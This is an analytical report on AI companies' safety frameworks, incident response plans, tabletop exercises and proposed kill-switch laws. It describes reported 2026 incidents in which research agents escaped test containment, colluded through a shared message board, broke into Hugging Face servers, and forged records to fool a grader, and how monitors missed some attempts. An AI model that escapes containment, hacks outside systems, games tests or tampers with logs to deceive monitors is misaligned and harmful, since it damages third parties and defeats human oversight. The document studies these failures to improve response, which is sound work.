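| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Low, previously very low | Models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain |
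| Automated research | Low | Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Low, with February's "very low" corrected to low | Contractors had used models without filters for eleven months |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold | Models may give dangerous groups significant uplift but can't replace rare experts |

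Anthropic raised the first rating because it was less sure of its arguments, even though it believes they probably still support "very low". Senior staff disagreed about whether to raise it. It is sensible to allow for the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong, and the same logic would apply to the other rows.

The second rating is harder to defend with evidence than it was in February. Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability have "saturated", meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. The company must rely more on its staff's impressions of how useful Claude is, which are difficult for outsiders to check.

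The report also covers an unreleased model. "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no plans to release it, though the company isn't slowing development in general, according to Axios. Including it makes sense because a model that sabotages research or speeds it up does so inside the company. But Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

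Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redacting material: meeting legal obligations, protecting intellectual property, withholding information that could help someone cause harm, and protecting individuals' privacy. It also allows redactions for other reasons. Typical redactions cover training methods and the names of organisations Anthropic works with. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the complete text. Until July 2026, the policy promised the complete text to all staff with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group a month before publication, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

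One of the August redactions removed an entire incident. The public knows this mainly because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages, asked it to look for omissions in the draft, and published its answer. Claude described the section it reviewed as largely faithful, but said the missing incident was among the most informative about whether the models are aligned. It thought Anthropic could have published an outline of the incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without making the change.

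A review by the model whose safety is in question can't replace an independent one, although it is hard to dismiss when it goes against the company. The trust could have asked for an outside review but had not. The policy requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. So in August, outsiders could not verify the most interesting page.

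### Outside grades

SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified the AI abilities at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

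These low marks partly reflect SaferAI's preference for numerical estimates. A company that wrote "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year" into its framework would gain points even if nobody could tell whether it had kept to that limit. The lack of conditions for a pause is a more serious gap, because a company can define such conditions without estimating probabilities.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct more broadly, including their transparency and their work on current harms. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which would probably lower its marks for pausing conditions and raise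 its marks for transparency.

### Rewriting a threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, and has the most reason to do so when a valuable model is about to cross it. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. In May 2026, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Three months later, it reported that its models may well provide significant uplift but do not meet the threshold, a conclusion it would have struggled to reach under the old wording.

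Anthropic says it made the change because the new version better matches the threat it is worried about. This reason has some merit. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, and the new wording specifies the bottleneck, as careful threat modelling should. But it leaves out a model that helps a team in some other way, for example by halving the number of failed experiments. Mowshowitz also accepts the replacement of experts as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

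The change also relieved Anthropic of only limited obligations. Crossing the threshold no longer requires the company to stop anything, only to apply ASL-3-strength protections to a wider range of requests and give policymakers its findings on the most worrying routes to harm. Anthropic may have cared more about avoiding an awkward announcement than about avoiding this work.

Companies reply that fixed rules go out of date, and Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy required a full set of tests every three months, but staff found that testing so often reduced the quality of the tests, so the company extended the interval to six months. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, because it concluded that the level of ability it had set as the threshold didn't justify ASL-3. Keeping either rule would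 have taken effort and improved safety little.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision is harder to judge. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold as other sources of improvement ran out, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration rather than a steady trend. This is reasonable for acceleration, but half of each year's progress, on a logarithmic scale, would then depend on AI systems, and a misaligned one would have many chances to interfere.

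Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and to accept some real sacrifices to do so. He would still let them loosen thresholds, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid making strict ones. But he expects companies to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act sensibly if a model is plainly dangerous but doesn't reach one. If he is right, the public is relying on the companies' judgement, and the thresholds mostly describe that judgement as it stood when they were last revised.

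Requiring advance notice of changes would answer much of the objection while still letting developers revise their rules. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, and apply any looser rules only to later models. A bad rule would then delay at most one model. Under this approach, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders or release it later.

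## Plans for when prevention fails

A developer can keep to every threshold in its framework and still have an accident. A contingency plan covers what happens next, and it has seven parts:

1. Detection: which signs raise an alarm, and who receives it.
2. A named decision-maker: who can stop a model at any hour without asking permission, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer.
3. Containment: how staff cut the model off from networks, login credentials and other systems.
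4. Pausing: what else has to stop while they investigate, such as training runs, tests or the service for paying customers.
5. Warning: whom the company tells, how soon and through which channel.
6. Recovery: what staff must repair, and what they must show, before work restarts.
7. Review: who works out what went wrong, and whether anyone outside the company checks the answer.

A gap in one part of the plan can waste the work done in the others. In the bank attack, a developer might spot its model within minutes and shut it down, but send the warning to a general enquiries address that nobody at the bank reads until Monday.

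### What company policies leave out

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company policies on severe risk implicitly assume prevention will succeed. The policies have clear triggers for stronger safeguards and name the bodies that decide, but they have no set response to a model that copies itself to an outside computer and then gets no further, or to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for the worst dangers, but thinks extra effort would now do more good if it went into the response.

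Even very reliable prevention eventually fails. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of serious failures, and a company faces 100 of them a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Mengesha explains the neglect mostly in economic terms. A company that prepares a good response pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to hospitals, banks and competitors. A written promise to shut a model down in given circumstances also limits the company's options when it is negotiating with a regulator or racing a rival.

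Other fields make these arrangements in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report worrying signs of disease within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for grading nuclear incidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during one. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead agency that keeps communication channels open between owners and operators.

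Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry for AI. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then notice, for example, that two companies were each counting on the other to warn power grid operators. A company might get lighter regulation or access to public computing for a good plan, and might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when events met the trigger in its plan.

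A filed plan shows what a company intends to do, though, which may differ from what it can do. The panel also could not ask about emergencies it had not thought of. Mengesha would use drills and real incidents to update the scenarios, which helps with both problems, but the scenarios would still not cover the first serious emergency that the panel failed to foresee.

### Degrees of lost control

A response that suits a small accident may be useless in a large one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). Their report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguishes three degrees:

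- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its cost stays below the level at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts an event as a national one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can stop it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as in human extinction.

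Containment and recovery matter most for the middle degree of harm, between a deviation and extinction. A deviation may do little damage even if the response is clumsy. Nobody recovers from extinction, so any plan for that case has to prevent it.

Stix and colleagues think researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies would cause people to lose control of a model, so they concentrate on conditions that people can already set. They recommend that anyone deploying a system ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or AI research itself, and whether a failure there could spread. They also recommend considering everything each tool would let the system do, including things nobody intends. They would give the system only the tools its task needs and the fewest permissions it can work with.

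Commercial and strategic pressure will probably wear these limits down. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. From then on, safety would depend on controls, constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. The best evidence so far on how such plans perform comes from OpenAI in 2026.

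### The Hugging Face breach

That spring, OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. They worked as agents, meaning each copy could use tools and pursue a long task on its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents wrote the earliest stray file on 20 April, to a shared internal service for installing software. On 12 May an agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour.

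On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July.

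By the end of 8 July, agents in the new tests had set up another message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its analysis, according to The Decoder.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Many agents already had the answer but believed that the automatic grader would check how they had got it. METR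 thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, while others had doubts but continued after another agent told them to.

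Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's staff investigated a further alarm and found agents attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response to the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) published its findings on 21 July.

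By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. METR links its end to many of the agents' runs finishing on 12 July, but could not establish why they finished. OpenAI's shutdown stopped the agents inside its own network but came too late to protect Hugging Face.

This was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale, since the known damage was small. It was less "easy to contain" than the label implies, because the company hadn't understood it.

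### Alarms that did not stop the tests

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and staff or alarms had picked up the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They saw a compromised server and repaired it. The company adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which is a plausible account of what happened on 5 July.

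It doesn't explain what happened on 27 June. The responders had already identified the message board and seen that agents were using the service to move through the network. They may have reasoned that hacking was expected in a hacking test. If so, the plan needed a rule that the test ends when an agent leaves the test area, whatever the agent is trying to do, so that a tired engineer didn't have to make that decision.

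OpenAI used the monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had made a better decision than they did in June.

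OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alarm on 19 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used this family of models. On 29 July it found one more version still running. A plan to shut a model down depends on someone having a complete list of where the model is.

Four days also passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and the first evidence linking the attack to OpenAI's models. When the two companies compared technical details on 20 July, they found the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence. A standing channel of the kind Mengesha describes might have shown the link on 17 July, when OpenAI was already in contact about its own data.

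### Danger before release

OpenAI had partly foreseen harm during internal testing, since it designed the test environment to stop models from making unauthorised contact with outside networks. But according to its chief scientist, the company misjudged how capable this model had become.

The Preparedness Framework helped less. Below the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards before release, but OpenAI never planned to release this model. The damage was also far below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

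The framework relies on tests to determine how dangerous a model is, but in July the test itself was dangerous. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. This is a sound way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it means the model has the fewest restraints when the company knows least about it.

This makes the surrounding environment much more important. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems used in nuclear plants, pointed out that the models could connect to a service for downloading software, so the environment was never sealed. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports her comparison with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Apollo's advice to consider everything a tool makes possible also applies here,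 because an installer looks harmless until hundreds of agents share it.

### New rules and a second escape

In August, OpenAI added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. It covers most of the seven parts. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

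OpenAI made monitoring of models' reasoning compulsory for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most specific changes concern speed. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alarms reach someone at any hour, and if staff can't show within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

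An incident tested the rules within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training was assigned to identify the author of a blog post. When its permitted search tool didn't help, it looked for other routes, found a gap in the network restrictions and put its questions to a public chatbot. It first checked the connection by asking for the capital of France, according to *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

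The alarm came within about 15 minutes, and a staff member responded a few minutes later. The system should then have ended the run automatically but didn't, and for a while the team was unsure whether the run had stopped. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), someone shut it down by hand after two and a half hours, which is five times the limit OpenAI had set a month earlier.

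The failed shutdown may have made the human decision worse. People who expect a machine to stop something have less reason to stop it themselves, so a plan with an automatic shutdown also needs a way to confirm that the shutdown worked.

OpenAI later found that agents had tried similar routes before and that its monitors had rated some of these attempts as less serious than they were. Another monitor, which should have detected the unusual traffic, did not cover this training environment. On 25 September the company announced its second pause in less than three months, covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models.

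### Whether OpenAI learned from July

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On a favourable reading, it did little harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the company disclosed its role although, as Booth reports, no law required it to. OpenAI then spent money and time on changes that helped it catch the next escape sooner. The table compares the two responses.

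| Part of the plan | May to July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff or alarms noticed the agents three times in six weeks before the break-in | An alarm sounded within about 15 minutes |
| Decision | On-call staff let the test continue in June | Staff were unsure whether the run had stopped |
| Containment | The last known version of the model ran until 29 July | The automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours |
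| Pause | Two weeks for the latest models | All training, testing and tool use by the most capable models |
| Warning | Hugging Face heard nine days after the break-in began | The public heard five days after the escape |
| Recovery | Tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day | Training restarted without internet access |
| Review | OpenAI and METR both published reports | OpenAI published a report |

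The time between the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the shutdown fell from about eight weeks, between May and July, to less than three hours in September. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more work on alignment, a considerable sacrifice in response to some questions put to a chatbot.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, draws the less favourable conclusion that the August measures were insufficient. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of their test environments before July and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. OpenAI had therefore already had several warnings that did little harm. The July incident differed because the victim was another company and the public found out.

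The September case was also an easy test, since it involved one agent pursuing a harmless question. In July, agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A shutdown delay of two and a half hours would have taken up nearly a fifth of that time. A drill could have revealed the fault in the shutdown system before the system was needed.

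Fast detection also depends on agents being open about what they are doing. The July agents wrote their plans plainly, but some were working on ways to falsify their own records to fool the grader. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read. A model with a reason to deceive its monitors might put more effort into tampering.

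OpenAI's record is weakest on warning other people. Kahn reports that after July the company acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. In June, one of these agents got round restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

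In another case, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had been almost unused for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI, which had kept quiet about the episode for weeks, admitted the next day that it had not disclosed it, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

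OpenAI has clearly learned to notice problems sooner, but it has not yet shown that it can reliably stop them or that it will promptly tell the people affected. Outsiders can't say much more, because METR's investigation excluded both OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. METR had records of most of the agents' activity, but there were so many that its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these were often unreliable.

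The changes OpenAI made before training resumed are more encouraging. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, and OpenAI announced it on 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The number of gaps is discouraging, but discovering them in a deliberate attack is much better than discovering them in an ordinary training run.

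### Anthropic's smaller escapes

Anthropic's incidents did less damage, but it was no better at detecting them. In April 2026 it disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. According to Booth, the company realised this when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

Claude models hacked three real targets during an evaluation in which Anthropic had mistakenly left the internet connection open. TechSpot describes this as an escape from a test environment, but the models had no barrier to break. The difference matters for prevention, because Anthropic needs to check that its test environments are disconnected, whereas a company whose model breaks out needs stronger containment. It matters less for the response, because in both of Anthropic's cases the company learned what had happened by luck or long afterwards.

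### Resilience outside the companies

If developers can miss what their own models are doing, other organisations have to be able to withstand the consequences. Mengesha argues that when institutions can't respond to a shock together and learn from it, society has to rely almost entirely on prevention, which can't remove all the risk. Peter Wildeford of the nonprofit AI Policy Network made a similar point to Booth after the July breach. He wants stronger containment, but also preparation in case even the best practices aren't good enough.

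The July breach supports the case for resilience. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, replaced stolen credentials and warned the public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A hospital could prepare by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, practising running its wards on paper and knowing whom to call at its software suppliers. These measures don't depend on predicting the right scenario, because they work whether the attacker is a runaway agent, a criminal with a rented model or a criminal without AI.

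Resilience also covers the case where a criminal group runs a downloaded model on its own computers. No company's contingency plan can cover this, because no developer would be alerted or able to shut the model down. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anybody can download, to match the abilities its agents showed in July.

Preparations like the hospital's take time, and an intruder can act before they are finished. The one in July needed only thirteen hours. Institutions therefore have to build this resilience before an attack, when the people who approve their budgets still see the danger as hypothetical.

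Many organisations can't afford strong defences or staff who can investigate a break-in. Hugging Face is a technology company with people who can do that over a weekend, whereas the German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Small hospitals and town councils are more like the wiki in this respect. Mengesha's point about costs applies to them as well, because a hospital that pays for better defences also protects its suppliers and neighbours, who contribute nothing. Public money or shared emergency teams could provide some of what these organisations lack. Developers could also pay part of the cost, since their models create some of the need.

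## Rehearsing a disaster and its political aftermath

OpenAI's staff faced two hard decisions in 2026 with little warning. In June they had to decide whether to stop a test because agents were moving through the network, and in September they had to judge whether a training run that should have stopped had actually stopped. A company can rehearse such decisions through discussion in a tabletop exercise.

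### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers choose a crisis, write an opening situation and decide who should take part. Most players play their own roles, while others play outsiders such as a regulator or a reporter. A facilitator describes the opening situation and then introduces prepared events, called injects. The players say what they would do, whom they would call and what they would need to know. Afterwards everyone reviews the decisions, and the organisers write a report that assigns each problem an owner and a deadline.

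A rehearsal of the bank attack might run like this:

- **9:00.** Payments have stopped at two banks. The players are the developer's duty manager, the banks' heads of security and an official from a financial regulator.
- **9:20.** One bank finds that the attackers are using the developer's model through a reseller. The duty manager wants to cut the reseller off, but a hospital group uses the same account.
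- **9:40.** The duty manager learns that only the chief legal officer can suspend a paying customer. The facilitator announces that the chief legal officer is on a flight.
- **10:10.** A reporter asks whether the model is acting on its own. Nobody knows, and the banks and the developer give different answers.
- **10:30.** The regulator wants to speak to an engineer at the developer, but the only number on file belongs to a lobbyist.

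In an hour and a half, the group has found a gap in authority, a missing contact and two press offices that contradict each other, all of which are easy to fix before an attack.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, so it does not test whether a system works. If OpenAI had held one before September, the players would probably have assumed that the automatic shutdown worked. Only a drill on the real system could have shown that it did not.

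An exercise can't show how likely an attack is either, because the organisers have already decided that it happens. If ten groups fail to restore payments, the banks' plans may be weak, or the organisers may have made the problem too hard. The players are also rested and know they won't be sued.

Someone still has to fix the problems an exercise finds. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials came away confused about which agency was in charge. COVID-19 arrived within months, and some of the same confusion returned. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills for AI emergencies, with the government revising its plans after each one. When they wrote in 2024, the National Preparedness Report, the US government's review of its readiness for disasters, did not mention risks from AI.

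### Three exercises about AI

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack involving an AI system. A second exercise, held that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data, dealt with an incident in financial services. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies should tell the agency and one another during an incident.

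Following the playbook is voluntary. It had existed for 18 months when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, yet Hugging Face and OpenAI still took four days to connect the attack to OpenAI's models. The delay suggests that the exercise produced a sensible procedure but did not make it routine.

RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first on nuclear weapons and then on cyberattacks. Players deal with a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what would have prevented it. In "Robot Insurgency", a recent version about advanced AI, they act as the president's senior security officials while cyberattacks disrupt American infrastructure. At first they don't know whether a foreign state or AI systems acting on their own are responsible. The answer matters because a government might threaten a rival that launched the attacks, but might need that rival's help if AI systems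 were responsible.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition in AI, covers years instead of hours. Teams play governments and AI companies that decide what to build and whether to cooperate. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between teams were destabilising, that weak cybersecurity often mattered, and that players made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust.

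Forty-three games is a lot for this kind of work, but the share that ended badly would not be an estimate of the real danger, because the outcomes depend on the designers' rules and the players' beliefs about AI. The problem is worse when someone plays the AI system, as in exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because that player can only do what a person imagines an AI would do.

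### Executives plan for the day after

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack large enough to cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

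The executives expected an argument over blame, whether the cause was a swarm of agents escaping a company's test or a criminal using a model already on sale. Curi's example of criminal use shows how hard it could be to assign blame. A hacker from China allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers with tools that used Chinese models, including DeepSeek. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data.

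Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. They evidently meant something worse than the July breach, which had already reached dozens of servers at another company. Axios gave no probability and did not define "major", so it will be hard to judge later whether the prediction was right.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly, but would face three obstacles. Many members of Congress are old and know little about AI. The economy has come to depend on spending on data centres, so a sudden halt could cause a downturn. And anyone can already download capable models, which would keep working even if the government ordered American companies to shut theirs down.

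Most of the effort went into educating members of Congress. The executives believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". The statement confirms that OpenAI rehearses emergencies, but not the story's new claim that it rehearses a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

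The rest depends on one outlet and largely on its unnamed sources. Curi does not describe a specific exercise with a date, a list of players or a result. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) attributes its account to Axios, so it adds no independent evidence. It is plausible that companies plan for a political backlash, as airlines and drug makers do, but outsiders can't tell how much of this was organised rehearsal and how much was worried conversation.

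The planners guessed correctly about the election. Democrats will control the House from January, and Senator Elizabeth Warren is poised to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to *How Elizabeth Warren Plans to Rein In AI Companies* (Greene, 2026).

### The proposals they expect to face

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The grounds for an order would include a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes a set amount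 of harm (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order could cost ten times as much.

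The revenue test could exempt the newest models. A system released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law might not cover it in its first year unless the department's rules count it together with older versions. The reporting deadline is also long for an emergency, given that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days.

The bill probably would not have applied to that breach. It covers only systems offered to outsiders and only incidents that happen outside structured testing, while OpenAI's agents were unreleased models taking a test. The dates suggest this is because Lieu's office already had a text before the breach became public. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI explained it. The breach then brought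 the bill attention, and many people read it as a response because Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part.

Curi reports that the idea has some support in the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) objected that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. A hospital or a payment company may depend on the same model that an attacker is using, as the duty manager found in the invented exercise.

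Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September (Stan (2026), *Hit the brakes*). Senator Elissa Slotkin, a fellow Democrat, has since called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres (Popli (2026), *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Neither call settles what would end a pause, which is the hardest question about one.

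A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, calls "the corporate death penalty".

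*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the ban could apply to a product already on sale.

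Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even a Democratic Congress would not be enough, because President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats are also split, and in August several possible presidential candidates avoided taking a position on a pause (Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026)).

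Sanders's office defends the bill partly by citing promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. It says the bill would hold the companies to those promises. Lawmakers can therefore use a frontier safety framework as the basis for a law, in a form the framework's writers didn't choose.

### The case for briefing Congress early

The planners' reasons for spending their time on Congress can be put as an argument:

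1. After a disaster, Congress writes laws quickly.
2. With so little time, it uses drafts that somebody has already prepared.
3. Developers understand AI better than lawmakers do.
4. Briefing lawmakers before a disaster will therefore lead to better laws after one.

History offers some evidence on the first two steps.

| Event | Law | Time taken | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, March 1979 | Requirement for emergency plans around reactors, June 1980 | 15 months | A 1978 report by federal regulators on planning zones around reactors |
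| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act, October 2001 | 45 days | Surveillance powers the Justice Department had already sought |
| Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | $700 billion bank rescue, October 2008 | 18 days | A Treasury plan from April 2008 to buy banks' bad assets |
| The same collapse | Dodd–Frank Act on financial regulation, July 2010 | 22 months | An article of 2007 proposing a consumer finance agency |

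Congress acted within weeks when it was giving the government money or emergency powers, but took more than a year to write new rules for an industry. Sometimes it hardly acted at all. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety, and the Interior Department changed the rules itself.

By this pattern, the kill switch is the proposal most likely to pass in the first weeks after an AI disaster, because it gives a department the power to act. A new agency with a licensing system would probably take much longer, leaving time for hearings. Briefing lawmakers early is most useful for the kill switch, because they would have the least time to correct a mistake in it.

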